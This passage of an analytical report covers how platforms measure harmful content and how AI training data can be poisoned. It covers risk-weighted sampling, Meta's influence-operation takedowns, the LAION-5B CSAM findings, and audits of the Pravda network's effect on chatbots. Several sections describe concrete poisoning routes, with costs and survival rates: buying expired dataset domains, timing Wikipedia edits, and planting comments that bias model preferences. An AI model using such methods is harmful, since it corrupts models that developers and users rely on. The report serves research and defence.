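At Pinterest, weighting by risk multiplied the share of violating items in the sample by 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 in three policy areas. As in the example, those factors probably overstate the reduction in labels needed. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, weighting narrowed the confidence interval by 46%. Achieving the same precision without weighting would have required about 3.4 times as many labels. When they raised the risk score to the fourth power, which concentrated the sample on the riskiest items, the interval was 2.9 times as wide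 as with ordinary weighting.

The estimate remains correct on average even if the risk scores are poor, provided that every item has some chance of selection and the platform knows that chance. The small constant in the formula keeps that chance above zero. If a platform sampled only items above a certain score, it would miss all the harm below that score, and reweighting could not correct for it.

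If a new kind of abuse gets low risk scores, most daily samples may contain none of it, so even a correct method will usually give an estimate that is too low and occasionally one that is far too high. A single wrong label on a low-risk item with many views can also raise the estimate as much as a real outbreak would. When an alert goes off, Pinterest therefore labels the same items again and has experts check those that most affect the estimate.

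Label error rates can also vary with an item's risk. If suspicious items are harder to judge, error rates measured on a convenient set of test items will not match those in the weighted sample, and using them to correct the estimate introduces a new bias. Dobi and colleagues avoid this by checking labels on a random subset of the same sample.

### Single posts and whole networks

Reviewers can recognize a violent image in a sample of views, but an ordinary-looking post gives them little evidence that the account behind it is fake. Platforms therefore also search for groups of accounts that act together. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes about 575,000 accounts that an operation had mass-produced in Pakistan. Most were dormant, so there was no content to classify. Another network had more than 500,000 accounts and Pages and used AI-generated posts that looked the same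 as ordinary ones to find targets for gift-card fraud. Investigators found such operations through coordination, unusual structure or information from partners.

Covert influence operations are usually much smaller. The table lists several from the same report, along with an older Chinese operation called Spamouflage. The figures for Spamouflage come from Tech.co's *Meta Deletes Thousands of Facebook and Insta ‘Spamouflage’ Accounts*, and those for the Iranian network come from Combat Antisemitism Movement's *Meta Removes Iran-Linked Network That Faked American Personas* (2026).

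| Origin or name | Accounts, Pages and groups removed | Followers |
|---|---|---|
| France and Spain, with Russian links | 38 | 184,200 of Pages, 5,400 on Instagram |
| Israel | 1,263 | 32,500 of Pages, 248,000 on Instagram |
| Russia, targeting Armenia | 51 | 9,600 of Pages, 10,400 on Instagram |
| Russia, targeting the EU and Ukraine | 21 | 1,300 of Pages |
| Iran, targeting the United States | 35 | 79,400 on Instagram |
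| Spamouflage | about 8,000 | over 500,000 |

The number of accounts removed is a poor measure of a network's reach. The network from France and Spain had 38 accounts and Pages, but its Pages had more followers than those of several larger operations. Follower counts do not measure persuasion, and some followers may be fake.

Removing a whole network of accounts can take down posts that a classifier would miss when judging them one at a time. Suppose 1,000 linked accounts publish 100 posts each, and a classifier catches 60% of the posts, leaving 40,000. If investigators find 900 of the accounts, removing them takes down 90,000 posts, including many that look harmless, and prevents those accounts from posting more. YouTube likewise removes all of a channel's videos when it terminates the channel, and Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement* lists 4,822,176 terminated channels in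 a single quarter. If an account is linked to a network by mistake, an innocent person can lose everything they have posted.

Meta concludes that disrupting influence operations makes them harder to run but rarely ends them. Doppelganger, Russia's most persistent influence campaign on Meta's platforms, stopped in late January 2026 but resumed in March with the same tactics and a new target, Hungary, which was about to hold an election.

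None of these reports gives the number of harmful views that each approach prevented, so the figures do not show which works better. The figures also include only the networks that Meta found. Meta counted networks from 81 countries, targeting at least 135 countries, but an operation that left no recognizable pattern would be missing from these totals.

### Early estimates of access to training data

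Meta also uses what it learns about influence operations to filter the data for its own models. Other developers know less about who wrote the text they collect, and outsiders have several ways to add material to that text.

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues examined image datasets that consist of links. The domain names of some linked websites had expired, so anyone who bought them could change what later users of the dataset would download. The researchers estimated that $60 would have been enough to control 0.01% of either LAION-400M (about 40,000 images) or COYO-700M (about 70,000 images).

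The researchers also studied Wikipedia, whose operators save copies for public use at predictable times. Someone who edited a page just before it was copied could get the edit into the saved version even if volunteers soon reversed it. The researchers estimated that this could affect 6.5% of articles. They notified the maintainers of the datasets and suggested defenses, such as checking that a downloaded image matches the original. The prices and access conditions date from 2022 and early 2023 and may no longer apply.

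Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the 9.97 billion documents in Dolma 3, the collection behind Olmo 3, so 6.5% of those Wikipedia documents would be more than 400,000. Wikipedia's small share is therefore little protection against an attack whose effect depends on the number of documents rather than their proportion.

### Text planted in public comments

Most web text comes from a huge variety of ordinary sites, many of which let visitors post comments. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much text planted in such comments would end up in a training set. Their method, called HalfLife, multiplies three probabilities:

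P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many training sets rely on, and detected comments on 3.4% of them. They replaced existing comments in saved copies of pages with their own text, which averaged 37.5 words. They did not post anything on real websites. A standard program for extracting text from web pages kept 71.9% of the comments.

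Finally, they ran the pages through the filters used for Dolma 3. Rules about matters such as length and repetition let 28.8% of the pages through, language filters passed 40.4% of the remainder, and a quality filter passed 47.1% of what was left. Together, the filters kept about 5.5%. The full estimate is

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

The filters keep or discard whole pages, so a comment's survival depends largely on the text around it. Pages with their original comments survived 7.2% of the time, which Graf and colleagues did not consider significantly different from 5.5%. They also had a language model revise the comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, but this did not significantly improve survival.

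At a success rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the training set. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million pages. Most attempts would fail immediately because the page does not take comments, so the attacker would have to post only about 6,500 comments.

However, the comparison with 250 documents favors the attacker. The poisoned documents of Souly and colleagues averaged about 1,680 tokens, while a comment of 37.5 words has about 50 tokens. Matching the total amount of poisoned text would take 8,400 surviving comments, which would require attempts on about 6.5 million pages. Nobody has tested whether 250 short comments inside longer pages would be enough.

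The 0.13% rate may also be too high, because many sites that display comments restrict who can post. In a separate count by Graf and colleagues, only 23% of pages with comments had forms that did not require an account. If the same proportion applied here, the rate would fall to about 0.03%, and placing 250 documents would require attempts on roughly 800,000 pages. The 23% figure is uncertain because that count includes far more pages with comments than Graf and colleagues scanned for their main estimate. They also did not measure how many comments real sites would delete as spam, and they tested only one developer's filters.

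Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is a larger share than Wikipedia makes up of Dolma 3. But an attacker would reach 0.13% only by trying every page in the crawl. Even then, 50-token comments in documents averaging 930 tokens would make up only about 0.007% of the crawl's tokens.

Advertisements did not give an attacker a way to add text to the training data. The researchers found no text ads in more than a million advertising slots on saved pages, because ordinary crawlers save a page before its ads load. When they fully loaded 10,000 pages, most ads appeared in separate frames that text extraction doesn't reach, and none of the remaining text came from advertisers.

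Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training, which can remove poison without anyone having to find it. Graf and colleagues rewrote pages containing four kinds of planted text. The random characters used to teach gibberish survived in 1.2% of the pages, and repeated instructions survived in 1.0%. Harmful answers survived in 70.0%, but the trigger meant to activate them survived in only 6.7%. Claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%, as expected, since a faithful rewrite preserves a text's claims.

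### What the planted comments did to models

Graf and colleagues then trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favored one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a statement favoring the chosen company than to the same statement with the names swapped. Clean models did so a little over half the time.

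The researchers set the poison share at 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of tokens. They trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the amount of poisoned text can be calculated. The table compares two of the models before fine-tuning, ordered by the amount of poisoned text.

| Poisoned tokens | Model parameters | Share of tokens | Increase in preference, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26,000 | 65 million | 0.001% | 3.0 |
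| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | 9.5 |
| 280,000 | 709 million | 0.001% | 11.1 |
| 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | 18.6 |
| 2.8 million | 709 million | 0.01% | 17.6 |
| 28 million | 709 million | 0.1% | 20.7 |

The effect followed the amount of poisoned text much more closely than its share. With about 270,000 poisoned tokens, and again with about 2.7 million, the two models shifted by similar amounts, although the larger one trained on 11 times as much text. The other three model sizes roughly fit the pattern.

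This is some evidence that, even without a trigger, how biased a model's opinion becomes can depend on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the training data. Clean text may contain too few direct comparisons of the two companies to counteract the poison. However, model size grew along with the amount of clean text, so the experiment does not separate their effects. The poison for each pair of companies was also only 40 short texts, repeated many times.

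Fine-tuning on clean conversations removed most of the bias, especially in larger models. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the increase at the highest share fell from 19.0 points to 2.6. The test used only 20 held-out statements for each pair of companies, so differences of two or three points are weak evidence that any bias remained.

Developers could avoid much of this risk by deleting all comments when they extract text from a page. They could also compare copies of the same page from different dates and treat newly added comments with more suspicion. This corpus-level defense would work even if each comment looked harmless.

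### Known illegal images in LAION-5B

Some rare material is easier to find because investigators have seen it before. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), Thiel, of the Stanford Internet Observatory, searched for child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset of links to about 5.85 billion images. Child protection organizations and technology companies keep lists of digital fingerprints of known illegal images. The fingerprints change little when someone resizes or compresses a picture, so a program can recognize a copy without anyone looking at it.

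Thiel started with images that LAION's own classifier had rated as likely to be unsafe, compared them with the lists, and then searched for similar images. He identified 3,226 suspected entries, about one in every 1.8 million in the dataset, and outside organizations confirmed 1,008 of them. A classifier with a false positive rate of 0.1% would have flagged nearly six million harmless images in the same dataset. Matching works at such low prevalence because unrelated images almost never match a known one.

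The total is a minimum because the lists contain only images already found and reported, many of the links no longer worked, and LAION's classifier had probably missed some illegal images. LAION withdrew the dataset and published a new version in 2024, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child protection organizations.

Random inspection could in principle put an upper limit on the amount of harmful content in a corpus. If a reviewer who never makes mistakes examines n random items and finds nothing harmful, the harmful share is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. If the reviewer finds nothing harmful in 10,000 documents from a corpus of 280 million, up to 84,000 harmful ones could remain. To show that there are fewer than 250, the reviewer would have to read about 3.4 million documents without finding one. No reviewer can catch every poisoned document when the poison looks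 innocent, so a sample that appears clean is weak evidence that the rest is clean.

### The Pravda network

Pravda, a network of pro-Kremlin websites, is the best-known suspected attempt to influence chatbots by flooding the web. It has about 150 sites, of which around 40 are in Russian and use domain names that refer to regions of Ukraine, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The sites copy material from Russian state media, pro-Kremlin influencers and officials instead of writing their own. They published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*.

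If all of those articles entered a pool the size of Olmo 3's, they would make up only about 0.036% of the documents, but there would be more than 14,000 times as many of them as the 250 documents that were enough to plant a backdoor in experiments. This doesn't show that the network has influenced any model, because its articles spread many different claims and filters may have removed most of the copies.

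In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers to relevant questions. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, criticized the audit for not publishing all its questions or explaining how it classified answers. They also objected that it used obscure questions and counted some answers in which a chatbot had identified the claim as disinformation.

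They ran their own audit in April 2025, asking four chatbots the same 13 questions four times from each of two locations, for a total of 416 answers. Only 21 answers, or 5%, supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers, or 8%, cited a Pravda site, but only four of those used the citation to support disinformation. Both audits asked about claims that the network was already known to spread, and neither estimates how often people encounter such claims in ordinary use. Because the second audit repeated its 13 questions, its 416 answers provide much less evidence than answers to 416 different questions would.

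The researchers disagree about the cause as well as the numbers. One explanation, called LLM grooming, is that the Pravda network's operators plant articles so that language models will learn from them or find them in a search. The other is that chatbots find little except Pravda articles when they search the web for a subject that reliable sources have not covered, which is called a data void. Alyukov and colleagues favor the second explanation because the chatbots cited Pravda only in answers to narrow questions. They cited it in 20 of 160 answers to questions that closely matched Pravda stories, 14 of 160 answers to NewsGuard's questions, and none of the 96 answers about widely debunked claims.

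That pattern is good evidence that the amount of reliable coverage matters, but it does not show whether the content reached the chatbots through training or live search. Poisoned training data should also have its greatest effect on obscure subjects, where little clean text contradicts it. Data voids and deliberate manipulation are also compatible explanations, since an operator can fill a void on purpose. According to an article in Lawfare, chatbots are both exposed to such content by accident and deliberately targeted.

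Nearly all the citations of Pravda came from Microsoft's Copilot. Copilot relied on OpenAI's models, as ChatGPT does, so the difference between the two probably comes from how they search the web. Google's Gemini rarely if ever cited Pravda, but it gave about 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim. Those answers may have come from training data, from other websites, or from a tendency to accept what the question assumed.

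Researchers can study the search results separately from the models. *SWARM* (2026) collects 2,183 documents that four search engines returned for queries about 20 pro-Kremlin narratives in nine languages, and labels each document by whether it supports the narrative. To test how much training contributes, auditors could ask a model the same questions with search turned off. They could also ask about claims that first appeared after the model's training ended, which it could repeat only because of search results or the wording of the question.

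Some developers now exclude the network's material even though the dispute is unresolved. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for 34 European languages whose training data omits websites on official lists of propaganda outlets. The developers still found propaganda in the remaining Russian text, so they sorted that text into 200 topics and deleted those with keywords related to geopolitics, history, war and LGBT subjects. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents, presumably including many legitimate ones. Filtering training data also doesn't protect a chatbot that later finds the same claims through a search.

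The most direct test of influence would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with the Pravda network's articles and one without. Any difference between them would understate the propaganda's full effect, because both training sets would still contain material from the state media and influencers that Pravda copies.
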